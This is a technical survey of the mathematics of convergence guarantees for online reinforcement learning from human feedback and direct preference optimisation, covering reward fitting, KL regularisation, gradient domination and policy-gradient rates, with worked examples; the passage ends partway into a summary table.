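# Convergence guarantees for online reinforcement learning from human feedback with neural-network policies

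## Online RLHF and what it means to prove that it converges

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model, usually a large language model, on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements by giving each output a numerical score, and the language model then learns to produce outputs that score highly. In online RLHF, people continue to compare new outputs from the current language model, and both models are updated in response. A convergence guarantee is a mathematical statement about where this process ends up and how much data it needs to get there.

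Online RLHF does not always produce a good policy. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), which describes a working online system for language models, shows the performance of earlier online algorithms collapsing after some number of training batches. Proofs that rule out such failures are easiest to obtain when the policy is a table of probabilities or a linear model. They are harder to obtain for neural networks, and often establish something weaker than "convergence" suggests.

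### The loop

In the theory a language model is a policy: a rule $\pi(y \mid x)$ that gives the probability of each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Training starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning. One round, as Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, runs like this:

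1. Draw a prompt and sample two answers from the current policy.
2. Ask a labeller which answer is better, and add the verdict to the dataset.
3. Fit the reward model to all the comparisons so far.
4. Find the policy that does best under the new reward model, less a penalty for departing from the reference policy. Go back to step 1.

Step 3 needs an assumption that links rewards to choices. Most of the theory uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which every answer has a true reward $r^*(x,y)$ and the probability of preferring one answer to another is the logistic function of the difference in reward:

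$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two answers have rewards 3 and 1, labellers choose the first with probability $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$. Fitting by maximum likelihood means choosing the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising

$$\ell(r) = -\sum_i \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big),$$

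where $y_i^+$ is the answer the labeller chose and $y_i^-$ the other one. Suppose 100 labellers compare the same two answers and 88 choose the first. The fitted difference is then $\log(88/12) \approx 1.99$, close to the true 2. Comparisons reveal differences only. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes none of the probabilities.

Step 4 maximises the KL-regularised objective,

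$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

in which the KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's, and $\beta > 0$ sets the price of moving. Take one prompt with two possible answers, worth 1 and 0, a reference policy that gives each half the time, and $\beta = 1$. The reference policy scores 0.5. A policy that always gives the better answer earns a reward of 1 but pays a penalty of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, so it scores 0.31, worse than no training at all. The best policy gives the better answer with probability 0.73 and scores 0.62. This small problem comes back several times below.

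In general the maximiser has the closed form $\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. The formula is exact when every probability is free to vary. A network has to approach this maximiser by gradient steps on its weights, and may not be able to represent it.

### What fresh comparisons add

Offline RLHF performs steps 3 and 4 on a dataset that somebody collected beforehand, often from the reference policy. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that the standard offline methods reach the best policy only if the dataset covers the whole space of prompts and responses evenly, and the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. An identity in their paper shows where the trouble lies. Write $\hat r$ for the fitted reward, $\hat\pi$ for the policy that maximises the objective under $\hat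 r$, and $\pi^*$ for the policy that maximises it under the true reward. Then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r^* - \hat r] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r - r^*] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi)\big].$$

The term $\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r - r^*]$ is the amount by which the reward model overrates the learned policy's own answers. Online collection can help correct this error because, if the policy drifts towards overrated answers, labellers see those answers in the next round. The term $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r^* - \hat r]$ is the amount by which the reward model underrates the best policy's answers. Fresh sampling may not correct this error, because the current policy may rarely produce those answers. Online theory must therefore address exploration, and some of its bounds depend on coverability, which measures how well a single data source can cover the outputs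 of all candidate policies.

The two regimes overlap in practice. Xiong and colleagues note that the developers of Claude and Llama 2 typically repeated the loop about once a week, and that the Llama 2 team started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the data throughout.

Online collection also makes the mathematics harder. The current policy generates the responses to be compared, those comparisons determine the fitted reward, and that reward determines the next policy, so the comparisons are not independent draws from one fixed distribution. The bilevel formulation includes this dependence by fitting the reward on data from the policy that is optimal for that same reward.

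### Four things a theorem can guarantee

Let $\theta$ be the trainable parameters and $J(\theta)$ the objective to maximize. Convergence theorems for RLHF bound one of four quantities.

- **The gradient**, $\|\nabla J(\theta)\|$. A parameter setting where it equals zero is a stationary point, whether or not it is the best setting.
- **The gap in the training objective**, $J^* - J(\theta)$, where $J^*$ is the highest value that any allowed parameter setting attains.
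- **The value gap**, the difference in true expected reward between the best policy and the learned one. Labellers' real preferences enter here, and the fitted reward drops out.
- **Cumulative regret**, the sum over all $T$ rounds of how far each round's policy fell short of the best. Regret is low when it grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average shortfall goes to zero.

A small gradient does not imply a small gap in the training objective. Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with a single parameter. There are two actions, worth 1 and 0, and the policy takes the better one with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14\sin\theta$. With no KL penalty the expected reward is the same expression,

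$$J(\theta) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 \sin\theta .$$

Its derivative, $\tfrac14\cos\theta$, is zero at $\theta = -\pi/2$, where $J = \tfrac14$. The maximum is $\tfrac34$, at $\theta = \pi/2$, so the gap at this stationary point is one half, the largest this policy can have. This happens even though the function is smooth and both probabilities stay between $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac34$.

A small gap in the training objective also does not imply a small value gap. If the fitted reward is wrong, perfect optimisation yields the best policy for the wrong reward. Even with the right reward, the KL penalty leaves a value gap. In the two-answer problem above, the policy that exactly maximises the objective has an expected reward of 0.73, while the maximum possible is 1. Many papers avoid this difference by including the penalty in the value of both policies being compared, and bound the gap in *regularised*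 value under the true reward.

Regret bounds convert into bounds on a single policy. If regret after $T$ rounds is at most $C\sqrt{T}$, a policy from a randomly chosen round has an expected gap of at most $C/\sqrt{T}$. The constant can spoil this. For rewards linear in $d$ fixed features, Chen and colleagues present a theorem that bounds regret, measured in regularised value under the true reward, by

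$$\tilde O\Big(e^{\,2r_{\max} + r_{\max}/\beta}\sqrt{\kappa d T}\Big),$$

where $r_{\max}$ bounds the size of the reward parameters, $\kappa$ is a ratio between two fixed policies' probabilities, and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. With $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ the exponential is about 163,000. The bound on the average gap then falls below 1 only after tens of billions of comparisons. They also describe a refinement that avoids the exponential. In its simplest setting, regret grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, or about $T^{0.52}$ at the same $\beta$.

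Sample complexity is the number of samples sufficient for accuracy $\varepsilon$, so its meaning depends on what $\varepsilon$ measures. Gaur and colleagues (2026) prove a sample complexity of $\tilde O(\varepsilon^{-2})$ for an expected *squared* gradient norm of order $\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon = 0.01$ corresponds to a gradient of length about 0.1. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, prove two kinds of guarantee for closely related objectives. For any differentiable policy, $O(\varepsilon^{-2})$ samples suffice to reach an approximate stationary point, which they note does not imply global optimality. For log-linear policies, which are softmax policies with scores linear in fixed features, $\tilde O(\varepsilon^{-1}\log(1/\varepsilon))$ samples reduce the gap in a regularised training objective to $\varepsilon$. The second guarantee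 is stronger and needs fewer samples, but it requires a narrower class of policies and a condition on the geometry of the objective. Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make the same distinction when they contrast their global guarantee with earlier work that reached only a stationary policy.

### Three sources of error

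A learned policy can fall short because there were too few comparisons, training did not find the best parameters, or even the best parameters are not good enough.

With too few comparisons, the reward model can be badly wrong. Suppose only ten labellers compare the two earlier answers, which have rewards 3 and 1. The better answer wins all ten comparisons 28% of the time, and the maximum-likelihood estimate of the reward difference is then infinite. Proofs prevent this by capping the size of the reward parameters at some $B$, and the bounds then depend on $B$. The bounds of Xiong and colleagues contain the factor $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma = 1/(2 + e^{-B} + e^{B})$ is the slope of the logistic function at $B$. The slope is about 0.1 at $B = 2$ and less than 0.00005 at $B = 10$. When one answer is far better than the other, nearly every comparison comes out the same way, so the labels carry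 almost no information about *how much* better it is.

Imperfect optimisation is a separate problem that unlimited data would not remove. Training stops after finitely many steps, possibly near a bad stationary point. Much of the statistical literature avoids this problem by assuming an optimisation oracle, a procedure that returns the exact minimiser of a training loss.

The choice of function class can also cause error that more data do not remove. In a simple example, three answers have a single feature, valued $-1$, $0$ and $1$, and true rewards of 0, 1 and 0. The reward model is linear, $r(y) = w \cdot \text{feature}(y)$, and the reference policy picks each answer a third of the time. By symmetry, the best-fitting weight is $w = 0$, which rates all three answers equally, and more comparisons would give the same fit. The policy therefore stays at the reference policy, with an expected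 reward of $\tfrac13$, although always picking the second answer would earn 1. Theorists call the part of an error bound that remains however much data is collected the approximation floor. They exclude it by assuming realisability, which means that the chosen class contains the true reward, value function or optimal policy.

A good bound separates the different sources of error. *On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization* (Gaur, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) bounds the squared gap in a reward-fitting objective by a sum of terms. Some terms shrink with more iterations, some with more samples, and one with a wider network. The other two are constants, one for the imperfection of the policy class and one for that of the value network. It takes $\tilde O(\varepsilon^{-7/2})$ samples to bring the terms that depend on iterations and samples down to $\varepsilon$. The constants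 do not shrink, so the bound can approach zero only if both are zero.

### Why it matters that the parameters are weights

In the two-answer problem the objective, as a function of the probability $p$ of the better answer, is

$$J(p) = p - \big[\,p\log 2p + (1-p)\log 2(1-p)\,\big].$$

This function is concave, and its only stationary point is the maximum at $p = 0.73$. The same holds with more answers. If training could change the probabilities directly, a small gradient would mean that the policy was close to optimal.

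Training, however, updates the network's weights, and the probabilities are a nonlinear function of those weights, so an objective that is concave in the probabilities is rarely concave in the weights. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that expected reward, which is linear in the probabilities, can be non-concave in the softmax scores even when each action has its own score.

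The damage can be worse than a loss of curvature. In a second example from the 2026 paper by Gaur and colleagues, the policy gives the better answer with probability

$$p(\theta) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac16\big(\cos\theta + \tfrac12\cos 2\theta\big).$$

At $\theta = \pi$ this curve has a small local peak with $p = 5/12$. When $p(\theta)$ is put into the concave objective above, $\theta = \pi$ becomes a local maximum with a score of 0.40. The best score is 0.62, and the untrained reference policy scores 0.5. Gradient ascent climbs *towards* the bad point from every start between $2\pi/3$ and $4\pi/3$, a third of the circle. In the sine example, by contrast, the bad point is the bottom of a valley, so any noise could dislodge the parameter. The trap at $\theta = \pi$ provably persists at every strength of the KL penalty.

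They also analyse a small neural policy with two weights, which gives the better answer with probability $\sigma\big(2\tanh(w_2\tanh w_1)\big)$. When both weights are zero, changing only one leaves the output the same because the product $w_2\tanh w_1$ stays zero. The gradient is therefore zero, although a small increase in both weights would raise the objective. In the two-answer problem, the policy stays at 0.5 although 0.62 is attainable. The same holds for networks of any width with two or more hidden layers when all hidden weights are zero, provided the activation function is zero at zero, as tanh is. Nobody starts training with every weight at zero, so the example has little bearing on ordinary practice. But it is a counterexample to the assumption, in any theorem, that all stationary points are optimal in a region of weight space that includes zero.

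### Gradient domination and the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality

To get from a small gradient to a small gap, a proof needs an extra condition on the objective. Gradient domination is the general name for conditions under which a small gradient implies a small distance from the optimal value. The weak form, which the 2024 paper by Gaur and colleagues uses, requires that for some $\mu > 0$ and all $\theta$

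$$\sqrt{\mu}\,\big(J^* - J(\theta)\big) \le \|\nabla J(\theta)\| .$$

The strong form is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality:

$$2\mu\,\big(J^* - J(\theta)\big) \le \|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2 .$$

Under either inequality, the gap is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so every stationary point is optimal. The inequalities differ in how tightly they bound the gap when the gradient is nearly zero. With $\mu = 1$ and a gradient of length 0.01, the weak form bounds the gap by 0.01 and the PL inequality bounds it by 0.00005.

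A simple function that satisfies the PL inequality is $f(x) = x^2$. Here the task is to minimise, and the minimum is 0, so the gap is $f(x)$. The squared derivative is $4x^2$, so the inequality holds with $\mu = 2$. A function can satisfy the inequality without being convex. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, give the example $x^2 + 3\sin^2 x$, which is not convex but has no local minimum other than the global one, and for which $\mu = 1/32$. They prove that each gradient step multiplies the gap by at most $1 - \mu/L$, where $L$ bounds how fast the gradient changes. In their example $L = 8$, so about 590 steps guarantee a tenfold reduction. With noisy gradients estimated from samples, the gap after $k$ steps is of order $1/k$.

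Softmax policies give an example of the weak form. Suppose there is no KL penalty and a policy chooses the better of two actions, worth 1 and 0, with probability $\sigma(\theta)$. The gap is $1 - \sigma(\theta)$ and the derivative is $\sigma(\theta)\,(1 - \sigma(\theta))$, which is the gap times $\sigma(\theta)$. For $\theta \ge 0$ the derivative is at least half the gap, so weak domination holds there. The PL inequality fails because the squared derivative shrinks much faster than the gap as $\theta$ grows. For very negative $\theta$, even the weak form is nearly useless. At $\theta = -10$ the derivative is about 0.00005 while the gap is almost 1. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) points out that any nearly deterministic softmax policy has gradients close to zero, whether the policy is good or bad. Gradient ascent on a tabular softmax policy does reach the optimum in the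 limit. But according to *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), in some environments it takes exponential time to bring the value gap below even a constant, so a convergence guarantee without a rate can be of no practical use.

Regularisation speeds up convergence near the optimum. *Almost sure convergence rates of stochastic gradient methods under gradient domination* (2024) shows that the tabular softmax objective locally satisfies the weak form of gradient domination without regularisation and the strong form with it. If training starts close enough to the optimum, the gap in the training objective after $n$ noisy gradient steps shrinks at a rate of nearly $n^{-1/3}$ without regularisation and nearly $n^{-1}$ with it. Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes about a million steps without regularisation and about a hundred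 with it.

Karimi and colleagues note that typical deep feed-forward networks have suboptimal stationary points, which rule out the PL inequality. Even without such points, the inequality can't hold everywhere for a typical bounded objective. The 2026 paper by Gaur and colleagues proves that no smooth, bounded, non-constant objective satisfies it over an unrestricted parameter space. If the parameters start at a suboptimal point and follow the gradient in the direction that worsens the objective, the inequality forces the gap to the optimum to grow exponentially, which is impossible when the objective is bounded. A policy network with bounded outputs and bounded rewards has a bounded objective, so any theorem that relies on the PL inequality for such a network has to restrict the weights to some region. Wu and colleagues project the parameters back into a ball around the starting point after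 every step. Gaur and colleagues derive the curvature they need inside a small ball, then prove that with high probability the parameters stay inside it throughout training.

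## Proofs for tabular and log-linear policies

The strongest convergence proofs for RLHF cover log-linear policies and tabular policies, which have a separate parameter for every answer. These proofs use an exact formula for the optimal policy. They also require the relationship between parameters and probabilities to be simple enough to rule out suboptimal stationary points.

### The closed-form optimum and DPO

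For a single prompt, the closed form stated earlier, with its normalising constant written out, is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z .$$

Substituting this expression for the reward into the KL-regularised objective leaves

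$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the unique maximiser, and any other policy scores below the maximum by exactly $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$. In the two-answer problem, the maximum score is $\beta\log Z = 0.62$. The reference policy has a divergence of 0.12 from $\pi^*$, so it scores $0.62 - 0.12 = 0.5$.

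Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the rearranged formula to train a policy without a separate reward model. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, so $\beta\log Z$ cancels. Replacing each reward in the reward-fitting loss by $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ gives the DPO loss,

$$-\sum_i \log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^+\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+\mid x_i)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^-\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^-\mid x_i)}\right).$$

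Fitting the comparisons and improving the policy become a single optimisation problem. In the two-answer problem, the optimum assigns probabilities 0.73 and 0.27 to the answers, and $\log(0.73/0.27) \approx 1$ matches the true difference in reward.

The cancellation works for any policy, including a network. The conclusion that DPO ends at $\pi^*$ needs two more things: the policy class must contain $\pi^*$, and training must find the minimiser of the loss. (The comparisons must also link all the answers, or the data leave some reward differences undetermined.)

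*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) shows that a log-linear class contains $\pi^*$ if the true reward is linear in its features, the reference policy is log-linear, and the policy's features can express every reward that the reward features can.

When the class does not contain $\pi^*$, the result of DPO depends on which answers labellers compare. In the earlier example, three answers have features $-1$, $0$ and $1$ and rewards 0, 1 and 0, and the best log-linear policy is the uniform reference policy. If $\beta = 1$ and labellers compare only the first two answers, the loss is smallest at $\theta = 1$, because the second answer's feature and reward are each one higher than the first's. That policy gives the third answer, which has reward 0, 67% of the time and the second answer only 24% of the time. If labellers compare only the last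 two answers, DPO favours the first answer instead. Unlimited comparisons of the same pair and perfect optimisation would not change either outcome.

Finding the minimiser is easy in the tabular case. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that if the sampling distribution gives every answer nonzero probability, the DPO problem is convex in the log-ratios $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and has exactly one optimum, even for preferences that do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. As with the RLHF objective, the problem generally loses this structure when it is expressed in terms of a network's weights.

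### Tabular softmax policy gradient

Standard RLHF has to maximize its objective by taking gradient steps on the policy. The basic convergence-rate results assume a known reward and exact gradients, so they bound the number of steps but not the number of comparisons needed.

With one score per action and no KL penalty, the derivative of expected reward with respect to an action's score is that action's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. In the earlier example of two actions worth 1 and 0, where the better one has probability $p$, the two derivatives are $\pm p(1-p)$, so

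$$\|\nabla J(\theta)\| = \sqrt2\,p\,(1-p) = \sqrt2\,p\,\big(J^* - J(\theta)\big).$$

The gradient-domination constant therefore shrinks in proportion to $p$. At a step size of 0.4, gradient ascent takes about 1,270 steps to raise $p$ from 0.001 to 0.5, and about 1.25 million steps to raise it from 0.000001 to 0.5.

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* proves that, for any number of actions, the size of the gradient is at least the best action's probability times the value gap. It also uses an example with three actions worth 5, 4 and 4 to show that no analysis can remove the dependence on the best action's probability. A third action can make the delay worse. With rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, a policy that started at probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 was close to optimal after 100 steps. Swapping the first two probabilities drew the policy towards the second-best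 action, and the policy took more than 7,000 steps to escape.

However, the best action's probability never falls to zero during training, so the value gap after $t$ steps is at most a constant divided by $t$. For $K$ actions and a uniform start, the bound is $5K^2/t$. A lower bound also proportional to $1/t$ shows that only the constant could improve. With ten actions, 50,000 steps guarantee a gap of at most 0.01. For a single-token answer chosen from a typical vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the same guarantee takes more than a trillion steps.

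A KL penalty improves the rate. The same work proves that with an entropy bonus, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, the gap in the regularised objective shrinks exponentially. This objective satisfies a PL inequality at each $\theta$, with $\mu$ equal to $\beta$ times the square of the least likely action's probability. In the two-answer problem, starting from the reference policy, that is at least 0.07 throughout training. With 50,000 equally likely answers it is $4 \times 10^{-10}$, so exponential convergence can still be very slow.

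Longer tasks add another difficulty because the bounds in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* for tasks with several states depend on how well the starting states cover the states that an optimal policy visits. The paper illustrates the problem with a chain in which reward comes only at the far end. If the chain has 600 intermediate states and the policy picks the right action less than a quarter of the time in each, the gradient is smaller than $10^{-71}$, so even computing it exactly would help little. The policy's value is still at least 75 below optimal, on a scale that runs to about 600.

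One remedy is the natural policy gradient, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, a measure of how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. For a tabular softmax policy, this cancels the probability factor that makes the ordinary gradient vanish. In the two-action example, each step of size 0.4 then raises the log-odds of the better action by 0.4, so its probability rises from one in a million to one half in 35 steps. In general, the value gap is at most $\varepsilon$ after $2h^2/\varepsilon$ steps, where $h$ is the effective length of the task, regardless of the number of states and actions. For ordinary gradient ascent with a penalty that keeps all probabilities away from zero, the same paper's bound grows as $h^6/\varepsilon^2$ and with the squares of the numbers of states and actions. Both results assume exact gradients, so they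 don't account for the difficulty of exploration. A policy that samples the best answer once in a million draws will rarely get feedback showing that the answer is good.

### Why log-linear policies have no bad stationary points

Log-linear policies share parameters between answers, as networks do, but a favourable property survives. Let the reward be $r(x,y) = w\cdot\phi(x,y)$ and the policy $\pi_\theta \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi}$, with the same features $\phi$ in both. Differentiating the KL-regularised objective gives

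$$\nabla J(\theta) = V(\theta)\,(w - \beta\theta),$$

where $V(\theta)$ is the covariance matrix of the features under the current policy, averaged over prompts. If $V(\theta)$ is invertible, the gradient is zero only at $\theta = w/\beta$, which is $\pi^*$. If it is not invertible, a zero gradient still means that $(w-\beta\theta)\cdot\phi$ takes the same value for every answer to a given prompt. Adding a constant to all the scores does not change a softmax, so the policy is still $\pi^*$ on those prompts.

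In a network, the gradient is the covariance between the derivatives of each answer's score with respect to the weights and the remaining error in that score. For log-linear policies, the error is a linear function of the derivatives, so the covariance is zero only when the error is the same for every answer. A network's error need not be linear in the derivatives, so the covariance can be zero while the policy is still wrong.

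Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) build on this structure in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, taking the linear reward as known. They prove that all stationary points of the objective on a finite set of prompts have the same value, and note that this does not establish the PL inequality. If the prompts cover the feature space well enough, the gap in regularised value over *all* prompts is of order $n^{-1/2}$ for $n$ training prompts, plus an optimisation error of order $T^{-1/4}$ after $T$ exact gradient steps, or $T^{-1/8}$ with stochastic gradients. Ignoring constants, an optimisation error of 0.1 requires ten thousand exact gradient steps or a hundred million stochastic ones.

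Without a KL penalty, the features need not express the reward exactly. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) studies log-linear policies with a known reward and a single state. It proves convergence to the best action under certain conditions, one of which is that some linear function of the features ranks the actions in the same order as the reward. The three-answer example does not meet this condition, because no linear function of its feature ranks the middle answer first.

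### Learning the reward from comparisons

Nika and colleagues compare RLHF with DPO on offline data, for linear rewards with $d_R$ features and log-linear policies with $d_P$. Assuming an optimisation oracle and realisability, they bound the value gap after $n$ comparisons, up to coverage factors, by

$$\underbrace{\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{\text{opt}}\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \sqrt{d_R/n}}_{\text{RLHF}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{\text{opt}}\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \frac{d_P}{\beta n}}_{\text{DPO}},$$

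where $\pi^{\text{opt}}$ is the policy with the highest expected reward. The term the two bounds share is the price of the penalty. If the reference policy gives the single best answer once in a million times, the divergence is 13.8, and at $\beta = 0.1$ this term alone exceeds 1, the largest gap possible with rewards between 0 and 1. RLHF can avoid the cost by setting $\beta$ to zero. DPO can't, because its other term would blow up. With 100 features and 10,000 comparisons, the statistical term for RLHF is 0.1. For DPO it is 0.1 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 1 at $\beta = 0.01$.

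They also replace the oracle with actual algorithms. Projected gradient descent on the DPO loss converges exponentially because the loss satisfies the PL condition, but each step multiplies the error by only about $1-\beta/n$. With the same 10,000 comparisons and $\beta = 0.1$, reducing the error tenfold takes about 230,000 steps. For RLHF, the reward model's error shrinks by a factor of $1-1/n$ per step, and a variant of natural policy gradient then closes the gap in the training objective at a rate of $e^{-t}/\beta$.

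If the true reward is not linear but lies within $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ of a linear one, the RLHF bound gains an approximation floor of $2\epsilon_{\text{app}}$. Nika and colleagues argue that DPO can avoid this floor, because its extra term is at most of order $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^*}\|\pi^*)$, where $\pi_{\theta^*}$ is the best log-linear policy, and $\beta$ can shrink as data accumulate. This advantage is smaller than it looks, because this KL term equals the amount by which $\pi_{\theta^*}$ falls short of $\pi^*$ in regularised value, by the identity at the start of this section. The shortfall goes to zero with $\beta$ only if the log-linear class contains policies arbitrarily close to the best policy, which Nika and colleagues assume when they require the divergence to stay bounded as $\beta$ shrinks.

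The online counterpart is an algorithm called PG-RLHF, from Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF*. It handles tasks with many steps, where people compare whole trajectories. In each of $N$ phases it

1. samples trajectories from the policies found so far and asks people to compare them with trajectories from a fixed baseline policy;
2. fits a linear reward by maximum likelihood;
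3. adds a bonus for states and actions that earlier policies rarely reached;
4. improves a log-linear policy by $T$ steps of natural policy gradient.

The output is a random choice among the policies from all phases. With high probability its value gap is at most the sum of five errors:

- **transfer error**, from using a linear fit on the sampled data to predict values where the best policy goes;
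- **policy optimisation error**, of order $T^{-1/2}$;
- **policy evaluation error**, of order $M_{\text{SGD}}^{-1/4}$, where $M_{\text{SGD}}$ is the number of samples for evaluating each policy;
- **reward estimation error**, of order $M_{\text{HF}}^{-1/4}$, where $M_{\text{HF}}$ is the number of human comparisons per phase;
- **exploration error**, of order $1/N$.

The transfer error is the approximation error that remains as more computation and data shrink the other four errors toward zero. It is zero for tabular tasks and for tasks with linear rewards and dynamics. Halving the reward error takes sixteen times as many comparisons. The evaluation and reward errors also grow as $\sqrt N$, so running more phases requires more data in each phase.

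Du and colleagues describe the total number of samples as polynomial, and estimate that human comparisons make up about $1/T$ of it. But the polynomial includes the inverse slope of the logistic function, which grows exponentially with trajectory length. If the bound on trajectory length times the bound on the reward parameters is 10, the reward error is multiplied by about 22,000, and offsetting this would take more than $10^{17}$ times as many comparisons. The paper also extends the algorithm to wide neural networks, in a version called NN-PG-RLHF.

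### On-policy DPO

In on-policy DPO, people compare answers from the current policy, and a DPO step then updates the policy using those comparisons. Researchers have recently analyzed how much faster this method converges than DPO on a fixed dataset.

*The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2024) studies tabular softmax policies with exact gradients. It proves that the reward difference the policy implies for each pair of answers converges to the true difference. If the pairs are uniformly random and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error in this difference after $T$ steps is at most $0.588^T$, which is below 0.01 after nine steps. With a mixed sampler, convergence is quadratic, meaning that each step near the optimum roughly squares the error.

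The logistic function is nearly flat for pairs of answers with very different rewards. The mixed sampler compensates by weighting each pair by $2 + e^{\Delta} + e^{-\Delta}$, the reciprocal of the function's slope, where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward. One version uses the true rewards, which are unavailable in practice. The other uses the current policy's own estimate, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and so collects its data online. With noisy gradients, the guarantee weakens to linear convergence down to the level of the noise. Both versions sample some of their data uniformly from all possible answers, which for a language model would mostly be gibberish.

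Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, measure convergence by the number of comparisons instead of the number of steps. Their policies are log-linear, their class contains $\pi^*$, and an oracle minimises the DPO loss exactly on each fresh batch. The parameters converge to those of $\pi^*$, and the policy converges in KL divergence. They explain this with a coverage number $C(r)$, which measures how much more the features can vary under $\pi^*$ than under a policy whose parameters lie within distance $r$ of the optimal ones. $C(r)$ is at most $e^{2r}$, which is about 22,000 at $r = 5$ and 7.4 at $r = 1$. With $n$ comparisons per round, the squared distance to the optimal parameters after an update is proportional to $C(r)/n$. Each round brings the policy closer to $\pi^*$, which improves coverage and makes the next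 batch more informative.

With rewards of bounded size and an initial distance of at most $R$, the number of comparisons needed to bring the parameter error down to $\varepsilon$ is of order

$$\frac{C(R)}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ offline,} \qquad \max\Big(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\ C(R)\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big)\ \text{ on-policy,}$$

up to logarithmic factors. The offline figure is a lower bound for any method that samples only from the initial policy. For $R = 5$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $C(R) = 22{,}000$, the formulas give 2.2 million and 86,000. The constants are much larger than this suggests, since the on-policy theorem multiplies the batch size by at least $2{,}800\,d^2$ for $d$ features. On-policy sampling also doesn't remove the initial exploration cost: the first batch still has to be of order $C(R)$, which can be exponential in $R$. Kim and colleagues do remove it with a second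 algorithm, which draws half of each batch from a distribution designed in advance to cover all feature directions. Two rounds of about $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons then suffice, with the error measured in the feature directions that matter under $\pi^*$. Their construction requires solving a design problem for every prompt.

Both analyses keep the original reference policy throughout. Some online methods instead use the latest policy as the reference for the next round. Under the closed-form solution, the policy after $K$ exact rounds is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{Kr/\beta}$. In the two-answer problem, the better answer's probability is 0.73 after one round, 0.88 after two and 0.99 after five. Kim and colleagues regard this as a flaw, because the policy collapses onto the highest-reward answer instead of converging to $\pi^*$.

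The same behaviour is the goal in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), where the policy is Gaussian with a mean that is linear in the prompt. Each exact round moves the mean a fixed fraction of the way to the true model, so online DPO with a moving reference converges to the true model, with no bias from the original reference policy.

### Which properties survive in a network

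| Property | What it is used for | Does it survive in a network? |
|---|---|---|
| The optimum is $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$ | DPO; exact policy updates | The formula still describes the ideal policy, but the network may be unable to represent it |
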